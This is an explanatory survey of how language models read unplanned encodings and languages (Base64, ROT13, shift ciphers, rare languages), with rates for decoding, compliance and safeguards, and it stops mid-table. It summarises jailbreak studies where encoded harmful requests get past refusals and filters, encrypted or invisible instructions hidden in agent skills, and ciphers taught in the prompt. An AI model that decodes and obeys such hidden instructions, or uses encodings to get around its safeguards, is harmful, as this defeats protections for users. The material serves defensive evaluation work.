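# Unintended input channels of language models: finding, documenting and closing them

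## What an unintended input channel is and where it comes from

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build chatbots on such models, mainly for people who write in ordinary languages. The models also respond to a good deal of writing that nobody planned for, including ciphers, file encodings and languages with little presence on the web. One harmless question in four forms gives an idea of the range:

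| Form | The question |
|---|---|
| Plain English | What is the capital of Finland? |
| Base64 | `V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGaW5sYW5kPw==` |
| ROT13 | Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Svaynaq? |
| Swahili | Mji mkuu wa Ufini ni upi? |

Programs use Base64 to carry data as ordinary characters. It writes every three bytes of the text as four characters from a fixed set of 64. ROT13 moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so W becomes J. No letter-by-letter rule decodes Swahili, so a reader needs to know its vocabulary and grammar.

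Saying that a model reads one of these forms means only that it recovers the question. The clearest sign is that it answers "Helsinki". The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* reports that the Base64 string above works as well on a chatbot as the English does. It also reports that models sometimes reply in Base64, decode the question without answering it, or refuse.

An input channel is a rule for writing messages as input from which a model can recover the message. The rule is a map e that turns a message x into a string e(x). Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) use this notation for ciphers in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*. The model receives x′ = e(x) and produces its best reconstruction, x̂ = d(x′), where d is whatever the model does to decode. Base64 and ROT13 give exactly one string per message, but a message can be translated in many ways, so the map for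 a language has to include a particular translator. For example, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) used Google's translation service to put their test requests into Welsh and Tamil in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*.

An input channel is unintended when the developer neither designed it nor declared it supported. For example, if a model happens to be able to read Swahili, Swahili is an unintended channel unless the developer lists it as a supported language.

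### Three rates for one channel

The decoding rate of a channel e is the share of messages that the model recovers correctly:

D(e) = (number of messages for which x̂ = x) ÷ (number of messages sent)

For a language, the test is "has the same meaning as" instead of "equals". Some studies give partial credit, so a model that can't do the task can still score above zero. Maskey and colleagues averaged exact matches with two measures of textual overlap, and the models scored about 0.06 on AES, a modern encryption standard they could not break.

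The compliance rate, C(e), is the share of instructions in the channel that the model acts on. The safeguard rate, S(e), is the share of harmful requests in the channel that the model or its filters refuse. The three rates can come apart in almost any combination. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Channel | Decoding | Compliance | Safeguard | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 98% | 97% | The model answers harmless requests and refuses nearly all harmful ones |
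| Code A | 95% | 90% | 40% | The model follows the code almost as well as English but refuses far less |
| Code B | 95% | 10% | 96% | The model usually prints the decoded text without acting on it, and refuses harmful requests |
| Code C | 2% | 1% | 3% | The model recovers almost nothing and replies off topic |
| Code D | 95% | 90% | 99% | The model follows the code, but a separate filter blocks harmful requests |

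A channel is a security problem when its decoding rate is high and its safeguard rate is much lower than in plain English. Only Code A meets both conditions. Code C has the lowest safeguard rate in the table but is nearly harmless, because a model cannot usefully answer a request it has not decoded.

Broomfield and colleagues set a stricter standard. They link pairs of inputs with the same meaning and harmfulness. They call a system safe across the link if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to the other, so a single failure breaks the guarantee. Code C would still meet this standard almost perfectly because an off-topic reply is harmless.

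This kind of confusion makes weak models look careful. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five small models harmful requests and scored "did not understand" separately from "responded safely". When the requests were encoded in Base64, harmful answers fell from 22.87% to 0.13%, but the models misread 65.60% of the requests. One model, Mistral 7B, answered a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Maddula warns that the automated judge may have somewhat overstated the misreadings, but safe responses also fell, from 76.87% to 32.93%.

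### Where channels come from

Developers train a chatbot's model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Web pages already contain codes, often beside an explanation, so nobody has to choose codes for this stage. If a page prints a sentence and then its Base64 form, a model that has learned the rule can predict the Base64 from the sentence. *LLMs Understand Base64* argues, without experimental evidence, that learning the rule is far easier than memorising every encoded string on the web.

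Some of the results from Maskey and colleagues fit the argument. They gave each model one worked example per cipher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 0.99 on the Caesar cipher (an alphabet shift like ROT13) and 0.98 on Morse code, but 0.07 on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but, by their description, uncommon in pretraining text. They concluded that models decrypt only the ciphers that occur in that text. They also mention another possible cause of the low Bacon score, which is that the cipher makes a message nearly eight times as long for the model.

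The evidence is firmer for languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six supposedly English collections of training text. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but in the largest collections that came to hundreds of millions of words and word pieces. One of the collections had already been filtered to remove other languages. The model RoBERTa tended to do better in languages that had more text in its training data, with rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 across the tests.

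*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examines small models, each trained on text in a single language, and still finds some ability to carry over between languages. An audit of the larger training sets found that about 1 megabyte in 1,000 was English that had leaked in by accident, too little to account for this ability. A developer therefore couldn't determine exactly which languages a model can use just from knowing which ones were in its training text.

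Strange characters also have to reach the model through its tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single bytes) and passes the model a number for each. Most current tokenizers use byte-level byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is large enough. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) lists OpenAI's o200k_base and the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Mistral among those that work this way. Because every character in Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, can be encoded as bytes, a byte-level tokenizer can accept effectively any of them, as *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) points out.

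Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that the tokenizers of two older models, BERT and T5, often replaced characters from non-Latin scripts with a placeholder, which destroyed the message before it reached the model. Byte-level tokenizers keep every character but may split one into several tokens. A letter of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three bytes, and it also takes three tokens if the tokenizer's training sample contained too little Hindi for it to merge them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a related difficulty with ciphers, most of which operate on characters or blocks, while models learn mainly from words and pieces of words.

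Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Instruction training then teaches it to answer, using examples of instructions with good responses, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Both have to generalise, since no set of examples covers everything people write. Instruction-following generalises a long way, and a model that can decode a Base64 question will often answer it too. *LLMs Understand Base64* guesses that this habit carries over from foreign languages, where a chatbot answers a question written in German and doesn't translate it unless asked.

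A model's training to refuse harmful requests may not extend to every form of input it can understand. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, observed that pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model has many abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. They called the resulting failure mismatched generalisation, and used it to explain why GPT-4 answered some harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in English. Because the models' developers keep their training data private, Wei and colleagues could confirm this explanation only indirectly. They also doubted that larger models would fix the problem, since a larger model can understand more encodings.

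The mismatch is not inevitable. OpenAI taught its o1 model the text of the company's safety rules and trained it to reason about them before answering. In an example from *Deliberative alignment* (2024), o1 decodes a ROT13 request for an untraceable payment method, recognises that the encoding is an attempt to get round the rules, and refuses. The example shows that a model can decode a request and still refuse it, though a single example doesn't establish how reliably o1 does so.

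A channel can arise after training. Through in-context learning, a model can pick up a task from explanations and examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). Someone can therefore invent a code, teach it to the model and use it minutes later. Earlier attacks taught models new ciphers by fine-tuning, which means further training on encoded examples. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, showed that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn new ciphers without it. The conclusion that models can decrypt only ciphers that appeared in their pretraining data was reasonable for the models of 2024 but is now out of date.

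Tools add channels too. Many chatbots can write and run short Python programs, and a few lines of Python will undo most simple encodings. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, used invisible characters to hide instructions in trivia questions, then tested five models with and without a Python interpreter. Across all conditions with a hidden instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it 0.8% of the time without the interpreter and 49.2% with it, while GPT-5.2 followed it 0.1% and 20.6% of the time. An inventory of channels based only on tests without the interpreter would have missed most of this behavior.

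### Reading a code, acting on it and getting it through

"The model can read it" is a claim about the model's best performance, so testers may help by telling the model that a code is present or by giving it the rule. This tests hinted decoding. In spontaneous decoding, the model has no sign that there is anything to decode. In Graves's tests, no model obeyed more than 1.1% of the hidden instructions without a hint or Python. With Python alone, the figure ranged from 0 to 11%, depending on the model and the encoding. With both Python and decoding instructions, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98–100%. Graves counted only obedience, so these figures leave out any instructions that a model decoded but ignored.

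The choice of test message also affects the measured decoding rate. Maskey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested on four simple ciphers, exactly recovered 71% of harmless texts but only 46% of harmful instructions. Since the ciphers were the same, the gap probably reflects refusals more than lack of skill, so harmless messages give a better measure of decoding ability.

The claim that a model acts on such input unasked is stronger, and it needs a test without hints. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chatbots a short ROT13 message asking them to call the sender Christopher, with no explanation. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all addressed the sender by that name. One message per system is too few to estimate how often this happens, but the replies are very clear examples of spontaneous decoding and compliance.

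The fourth chatbot Sweigart tested, Claude Opus 4.6, never replied because a safety filter paused the chat. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model itself could read the message. Whether "the deployed system lets it through" depends on filters like this one as much as on the model. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* describes such filters as classifiers that look for dangerous inputs and outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Base64 strings, hexadecimal sequences and other encoded data can set them off by mistake, according to the same page. A developer can use these filters to raise a channel's safeguard rate, but they will also block some people who have done nothing wrong.

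Filters can also fail because they cannot read the input. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter built on a model that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. Rivasseau reports the same weakness in commercial classifiers, which cannot read text in a newly taught cipher.

This leaves a developer with three practical questions. The first is whether anyone can list a model's channels. The list would grow with each more capable model. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably follow ROT13 but that GPT-5 might, and in Sweigart's test GPT-5.2 did. A complete list looks hopeless because users can also teach a model new codes in the prompt, and there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to scramble the alphabet alone.

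Another question is whether training can close a channel, by removing the model's ability to read it or by making refusals work as well there as in English. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes a model that refuses particular formulations from one that avoids the harm however the request is made. Training on a known code might produce only the first kind of model.

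The inventory is a dated list of the channels that testers found, with the methods they used and the rates they measured. It is still an open question whether a developer should include it in the model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Including it would let users and auditors know what the model reads, but would also give attackers that information.

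## Base64, ROT13 and other well-known codes

In 2023 Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests to three chatbots, first in plain English and then disguised in many ways. Half of the requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the other half from a set of attacks that Anthropic had collected. The developers had used examples like these in safety training, so the models should have handled them well. The researchers read every reply and marked it as an on-topic answer, a refusal or unclear. Unclear replies were off topic, usually because the model had not understood the request.

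| Model | Form of the request | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain English | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude v1.3 | Plain English | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Claude v1.3 | ROT13 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain English | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

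Each request accounts for three percentage points, so the gap between 34% and 38% is not meaningful. The gap between plain English and Base64 is far too large to be chance, but it overstates the effect of encoding the input alone, because the models also had to reply in Base64. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are the best evidence for mismatched generalisation. This weaker model could not follow even a harmless request in Base64, so attackers gained nothing by using the encoding. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 but not to reliably refuse harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. They also doubted that developers could fix such problems one at a time. Claude v1.3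 refused every role-play attack in the study, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. It was still vulnerable to Base64 attacks.

All of these models are now several generations old. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (Chen, Chen and Yu, October 2026) reports results for much newer models, though for Caesar text and not for Base64. The researchers tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Agents can load "skills", files of instructions that outsiders publish, and the researchers hid an encoded instruction in such files. They tested each model on 139 combinations of hidden instruction and ordinary task, and included a note that the text was encoded and a guide to the cipher.

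| Model | Tried to decode | Recovered the whole instruction | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 91.4% | 84.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 78.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62.6% | 60.4% | 20.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.1% | 55.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.6% | 53.2% | 31.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 56.8% | 46.8% | 20.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 33.1% | 25.9% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 23.0% | 15.1% | 5.0% |

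An inventory that listed GPT-6-Sol's decoding rate for Caesar text as 26% would badly understate its ability, because the model mostly didn't attempt to decode the text. In a second test, the Caesar text contained the password to a further layer of encryption, and GPT-6-Sol recovered the final instruction 94.2% of the time, which required reading the Caesar text first. How often a model decodes instructions is also a poor predictor of whether it will follow them. Qwen3.8-27B recovered more instructions than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but carried out far fewer.

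### Why GPT-4 could read ROT13 but not ROT12

ROT13 is one of 25 shift ciphers, which differ only in how far they move each letter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used them in *Embers of Autoregression* to separate how hard a task is from how often it appears on the web, which are usually correlated.

Take the sentence "They crossed the river by goat". Its last word is "tbng" in ROT13 and "iqcv" in ROT2. To decode either, number the alphabet from a = 0 to z = 25, subtract the shift, and add 26 to any negative result:

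| Step | ROT13 | ROT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded word | t, b, n, g | i, q, c, v |
| Positions in the alphabet | 19, 1, 13, 6 | 8, 16, 2, 21 |
| Subtract the shift | 6, −12, 0, −7 | 6, 14, 0, 19 |
| Add 26 to negative numbers | 6, 14, 0, 19 | 6, 14, 0, 19 |
| Decoded word | g, o, a, t | g, o, a, t |

A person who can use ROT13 can also use ROT2, and would probably find ROT2 easier. But ROT13 is about 60 times as common on the web, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A shift of three is common because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of one because it makes the simplest example. Shifts of 13, three and one were the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text.

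McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 alphabet shifts. They told it the shift and showed it one example, so this was hinted decoding. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of one, 76% at three and about half at thirteen (ROT13). At every other shift, including two, twelve and fourteen, it scored below 3%. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at thirteen and none at any other shift. Trouble with spelling can't explain the low scores, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly.

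The message matters as well as the code. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ROT13 sentences taken from a news site, but only 13% of sentences whose words the researchers had replaced and shuffled into nonsense. A program that applied the rule would score the same on both. McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the encoded text, and the second measures how likely the message is in ordinary English. For a reader who knows ROT13 perfectly, "tbng" fits only "goat", so the second factor makes no difference. Suppose instead that a reader is slightly unsure of the rule, and puts the chance of seeing "tbng" at 0.90 if the word is "goat" and 0.02 if it is "boat". Suppose also that "They crossed the river by" continues with "boat" 30% of the time and "goat" 0.1% of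 the time. (All four numbers are invented.) The products are 0.0009 for "goat" and 0.006 for "boat", so the reader favors the wrong word by almost seven to one. McCoy and colleagues argue that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, but they don't claim that it does.

When the researchers changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but odd one, both models produced the usual word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 changed a plan to collaborate with "otters" to "others". With largely unfamiliar shifts, it produced famous text instead, decoding a ROT10 sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". This tendency toward familiar text may also explain why Mistral 7B answered a Base64 request with *Hamlet* in Maddula's tests.

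A tester who uses only ordinary sentences will therefore count some of the model's correct guesses as decoding. This is still the right test for safety purposes, because real requests are mostly ordinary sentences too.

### Decoding step by step

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for the answer directly. A year later, in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to write out the decoding letter by letter. The test messages were seven-letter strings, ranging from common words to nonsense. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without the written steps and averaged 32% with them.

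The researchers found signs of real but unreliable reasoning. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from one to twelve and recovered towards 25, because moving back 25 letters is the same as moving forward one. A shift of n therefore takes n or 26 − n steps per letter, whichever is smaller. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time. It would decode a seven-letter word correctly 81% of the time at a shift of three, which takes 21 steps, and 43% of the time at a shift of twelve, which takes 84.

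Accuracy jumped at ROT13, although on this account it should be the hardest shift, at 91 steps. This points to memorisation. GPT-4 decoded 70 of 100 common words in ROT13, and for 55 of those 70 the letters it had written out contained a mistake. At a shift of four it decoded 53 common words, 34 of them after a mistake. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for ROT13 the model could also go directly from the encoded word to the answer, and so correct its own working. The likelihood of the message mattered again, since GPT-4 decoded only 26 of 100 nonsense strings in ROT13 and 8 at a shift of four.

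GPT-4 was almost perfect on the same task with numbers in place of letters, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. But when the researchers told it to work out each letter and print an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about the level it had reached without any steps. GPT-4 could therefore read a rare shift only when it could write out the steps, and an inventory has to record whether the tester let it do so.

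### Benchmarks that cover many ciphers

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps without being asked, so they should depend less on how common a code is. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies nine ciphers to the same 501 texts and includes one worked example of each cipher in its prompt. The table gives the share of texts that three of its seven models decoded exactly. Of these three, only o4-mini is a reasoning model.

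| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (shift of three) | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Atbash (alphabet reversed, so A becomes Z) | 90% | 17% | 88% |
| Morse code | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| Bacon (five characters for each letter) | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rail fence (letters rearranged in a zigzag) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Vigenère (shift changes with a keyword) | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Playfair (letters encrypted in pairs) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
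| AES and RSA (modern encryption) | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Atbash is as simple as Caesar but less common in training text. GPT-4o could hardly use it, while o4-mini, which is probably a much smaller model according to the benchmark paper, read it almost as well as Caesar. Reasoning did not help with Bacon's cipher. That failure is probably due more to the cipher's rarity than to the extra length of its text, because Morse code lengthens a message almost as much (6.9 times for GPT-4's tokenizer) and all three models read Morse well.

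Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, set a harder test. They wrote 262 texts of the kind that people might want to encrypt, such as passport details and financial records, and applied nine ciphers to each, which gave 2,358 problems. A model saw three pairs of plain and encoded text, had to work out the rule for itself, and scored only if every character was right. Three of the ciphers were the researchers' own designs. These are the results for two general models and two reasoning models:

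| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o (August 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | o1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 83% | 38% | 73% | 60% |
| Atbash | 75% | 3% | 59% | 79% |
| Polybius (letters as grid positions) | 73% | 0% | 44% | 79% |
| Vigenère | 2% | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Text reversed | 64% | 25% | 11% | 15% |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 7% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| DualAvgCode (custom) | 5% | 0% | 24% | 50% |
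| ParityShift (custom) | 58% | 1% | 13% | 12% |
| WordShift (custom) | 39% | 8% | 8% | 30% |
| Average | 45% | 9% | 26% | 41% |

The custom ciphers are the most informative, because a model could not have memorised them under these names and rules. DualAvgCode is a partial exception, since Li and colleagues based it on a puzzle that OpenAI published when it announced o1. ParityShift has no such source, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, decoded 58% of it from three examples. This result is hard to reconcile with the cryptanalysis benchmark's conclusion that models decode only what occurs in their pretraining data.

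Decoding rates also depended heavily on the test. Telling DeepSeek-R1 which cipher had been used raised its average score by 32 points, compared with 5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 scored 48% on short texts and 34% on long ones. Noise lowered every model's score. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 59% to 25%, so newer models still relied on the text being likely English, as GPT-4 had. The poor scores on reversed text are odd, because reversal is about the simplest code there is. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often overanalysed easy problems and arrived at a wrong rule.

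*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests models on breaking encryption systems, which is a different task from reading a message in a known code. On one problem, a Claude model recalled a published attack, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 derived the attack from a trigonometric identity without citing a source. A model that can derive a method this way does not need to have seen it before. However, *Rashid* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 could not undo an unknown letter-for-letter substitution when the underlying language was also unknown, even with instructions on how to proceed.

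### Decoding and refusing in the same test

Neither benchmark measures whether a model would refuse a harmful message. Maskey and colleagues measured this in 2025 with five models and the nine ciphers from the cryptanalysis benchmark. For each cipher, they asked the models to decrypt 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 openings of harmful answers.

As the previous section reported, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded fewer harmful instructions than harmless texts. The results for individual ciphers suggest that refusals explain only part of the gap:

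| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless texts decoded exactly | Harmful instructions decoded exactly | Average similarity for harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 99% | 64% | 0.70 |
| Morse | 95% | 61% | 0.69 |
| Atbash | 90% | 58% | 0.92 |

The similarity score compares the output with the true message letter by letter, and runs from 0 to 1. In Caesar and Morse it fell along with the exact matches, as it would if Claude had refused about a third of the time. In Atbash it stayed at 0.92, so Claude decoded most of the harmful text with only small errors. The simplest reading is that Claude's refusals worked less well in the less common code, as mismatched generalisation predicts. GPT-4o withheld very little in any code, and decoded 42% of harmful instructions exactly, compared with 48% of harmless texts.

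Whether a model should refuse to decrypt a harmful instruction is debatable. Maskey and colleagues argue that decrypting the instruction is not the same as obeying it, and they count a refusal to decrypt as excessive caution. They want the model to decode the text, notice what it says and then respond with care.

They also tried several general-purpose filters on GPT-4o. The figures are the shares of texts decoded exactly, averaged over Caesar, Atbash, Morse and Bacon:

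| Filter | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 42% |
| Input: block improbable text | 26% | 23% |
| Input: Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 48% | 41% |
| Output: Llama Guard | 49% | 5% |
| Output: the model checks its own answer | 48% | 6% |

The filter against improbable text blocked nearly everything in Caesar and Atbash, harmful or not, and let Morse code through. Llama Guard made almost no difference when it checked inputs, because it received only encoded text. It worked well on outputs, because by then GPT-4o had turned the message into English. That advantage would disappear if the reply were encoded too, as in the Base64 test of 2023. A later section covers a separate remedy, classifiers trained on encoded text.

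### Searching the training data for codes

These results suggest that a developer could easily start an inventory by searching its training data for known codes, counting them, and testing the model on the most common. This would have worked well for GPT-4 on shift ciphers, since the three most common shifts in C4 were the three it could decode. Outsiders have to use public collections like C4 as a stand-in for the training data.

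The number of times a code appears in training data is an imperfect guide to how well a model can decode it. ROT13 was by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better at shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the kind of document matters, because ROT13 appears mostly on forums and the other two mostly in explanations of ciphers. An explanation usually prints the message beside its encoded form, and a forum post may not, so it would make sense to count such pairs separately.

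Counting can also miss variants of a common code. Pig Latin moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", but its users disagree about words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another public collection, McCoy and colleagues found 68 descriptions that add "way" to such words, 46 that add "ay", 26 that add "yay", 8 that add "hay" and none that add "say". These counts predicted how well models wrote each version, but made no significant difference to how well they read it. GPT-4 read the "say" version about as well as the others. Codes can also be combined. When Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 choose its own disguise for a request, it chose Spanish written in leetspeak (numbers and symbols in place of similar-looking letters).

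The corpus search works even less well for reasoning models, because they can read codes that are rare in the data or absent from it. The search still gives a list of codes to test first, but it is little help in deciding which codes to leave out. A developer would do better to add whole families of simple rules, such as all 25 shifts, reversed alphabets and reordered letters, and to test each with and without written reasoning. Random codes and codes built from several others need different methods, which are covered later.

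The tester must then decide how accurately a model has to decode a text to count as reading it. In the cryptanalysis benchmark, GPT-4o decoded only 17% of Atbash texts exactly, but its average similarity score was 0.66, compared with about 0.19 for random guesses. An inventory with a cut-off at 50% exact matches would leave Atbash out, although GPT-4o recovered a good part of most messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a more extreme case, with 4% exact matches on Caesar text and a similarity of 0.46.

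A similarity score doesn't establish whether a model has read an encoded message either, because it treats all letters alike. Gemini decoded one Caesar sentence about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, as a sentence about "the construction of blue box9". It got the rest right and scored 0.70, but a model that made this mistake with a question about CRISPR could not have answered the question. A correct answer to a harmless encoded question is still the clearest sign that a model has read it.

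## Which languages five models say they know, and which they use

A tester can generate all 25 alphabet shifts with a few lines of code, but testing the world's roughly 7,000 languages requires real text in each one and some way to check the answers. Asking a model which languages it knows would take much less work. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tried this with five models available in early 2026, then compared the answers with what the models could do. The study is the closest thing to a published inventory of languages, and it shows that a model's own list is a poor basis for one.

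They use the term incidental multilingualism for language abilities that arise mainly as a side effect of other decisions, such as training on a huge and uneven collection of web text. The opposite is multilingualism by design, where a developer sets goals for languages and chooses data, training and tests to meet them. An incidental ability stops being an unintended channel if the developer later declares the language supported.

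Mukherjee and colleagues also separate three meanings of "language support": the languages a model names when asked, the languages in which it can write recognisable text, and the languages in which it can reliably do useful tasks. An input channel requires only that the model can read a language, which is not quite the same as any of these. In their example, a model that is excellent at Spanish and Portuguese might follow an instruction in Mirandese, a small related language of Portugal, but write Mirandese badly.

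### Twenty versions of one question

The study worked like this:

1. The researchers asked each model for a list of its supported languages, using 20 different English wordings. One was a plain request, for example, and another said that the list was for procurement.
2. For each of the 20 lists, they asked the model to write a sentence in every language on it.
3. They ran each sentence through GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text, and counted the language as confirmed if GlotLID agreed.
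4. They counted the languages that appeared in at least one list (the union) and in all 20 (the intersection), before and after the check.

They then asked each model whether it could write or speak each language it had confirmed at least once.

| Model | Named in at least one list | Named in all 20 | Confirmed in at least one | Confirmed in all 20 | "Yes" in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
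| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 28 | 134 | 25 | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 38 | 140 | 33 | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 1 | 134 | 1 | 64.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 7 | 35 | 7 | 70.0% |

Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on the wording, and English was the only language in every list. In the follow-up, it answered "no" for more than a third of the languages in which it had already written a sentence that GlotLID recognised.

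Counting only the languages that appear in all 20 of a model's lists makes the models look less consistent than they are, because a single short list can reduce the count to almost nothing. If each language had an independent 95% chance of appearing in each list, only about 36% of the languages would appear in all 20 (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Three of the smaller models in the study, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had no language that appeared in all 20 answers, because at least one wording produced no usable list or a very different one.

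The union has the opposite fault, because a language that a model names in only one list out of ten on average would still have an 88% chance of being included. An inventory would be more informative if it gave the share of lists containing each language.

### How much GlotLID can confirm

GlotLID covers far more languages than any of the five models said it knew. Kargaran, Imani and colleagues built it to identify 1,665 languages (*GlotLID*, 2023), and a later version has more than 2,000 labels. Its accuracy is a greater limitation than its coverage. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on ten samples of known text in each of 201 languages. It gave exactly the right code for 81.4% of them and no decision for 9.1%.

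At that rate, a model that wrote perfectly in 187 languages would have about 152 confirmed. GPT-5.4 lost 53 languages in the check, so GlotLID's errors could account for about 35 of them. The estimate is rough because the 201 languages in the test were not the same as the 187, and a language that appeared in several lists had several chances to pass.

Extra chances don't help if the error is in the language label. Mukherjee and colleagues list Albanian as outside Claude Opus 4.6's confirmed set, although the model translated an Albanian sentence correctly. A mismatch of language codes is a more likely explanation than the model leaving Albanian out, since it named 187 languages and Albanian has millions of speakers. The international standard has one code for Albanian as a whole and another for Tosk, the variety on which the modern written language is based. If the model gave one code and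 GlotLID gave the other, the sentence would fail however good it was.

People disagree about such labels too. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) had volunteers label web text in 109 languages, and most of the real disagreements were over which kind of Arabic a line was in. For the languages it covers, GlotLID averaged an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, of 68.6 out of 100 on this web text, compared with 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences. Sentences written by a chatbot are probably closer to the clean text, so the lower score understates how well GlotLID identifies them. But for most rare languages GlotLID was trained mainly on Bible translations, and it may not recognise an everyday sentence as easily as a verse.

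Replacing GlotLID with a language model would make language identification worse. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID 90.0 on 1,351 languages. The two scored nearly the same on 76 widely supported languages.

The check can also be too easy to pass. GlotLID identifies the language of a sentence but doesn't test whether the sentence makes sense, so a model could pass with one memorised phrase.

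### What the models did in 203 languages

Mukherjee and colleagues also gave the five models tasks in 203 languages, including English. The models wrote short stories, held practice conversations with a language learner, translated into and out of English, and wrote Python programs from descriptions. A separate test required longer texts in 141 languages.

The story and translation prompts gave the models the option of saying they couldn't do the task, but the models rarely used it. Across the main tasks, they typically attempted more than 94% of requests, and often more than 98%. When a model couldn't handle a language, it usually replied in the wrong language, translated badly or wrote a program that didn't work. A tester therefore can't treat an attempt as a sign that the model has read the message.

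In this table, the translation score (ChrF++) measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column covers the 14 languages with the fewest digital resources.

| Model | Languages named in any list | Translation into English | Programs that passed the tests | Long texts in the right language |
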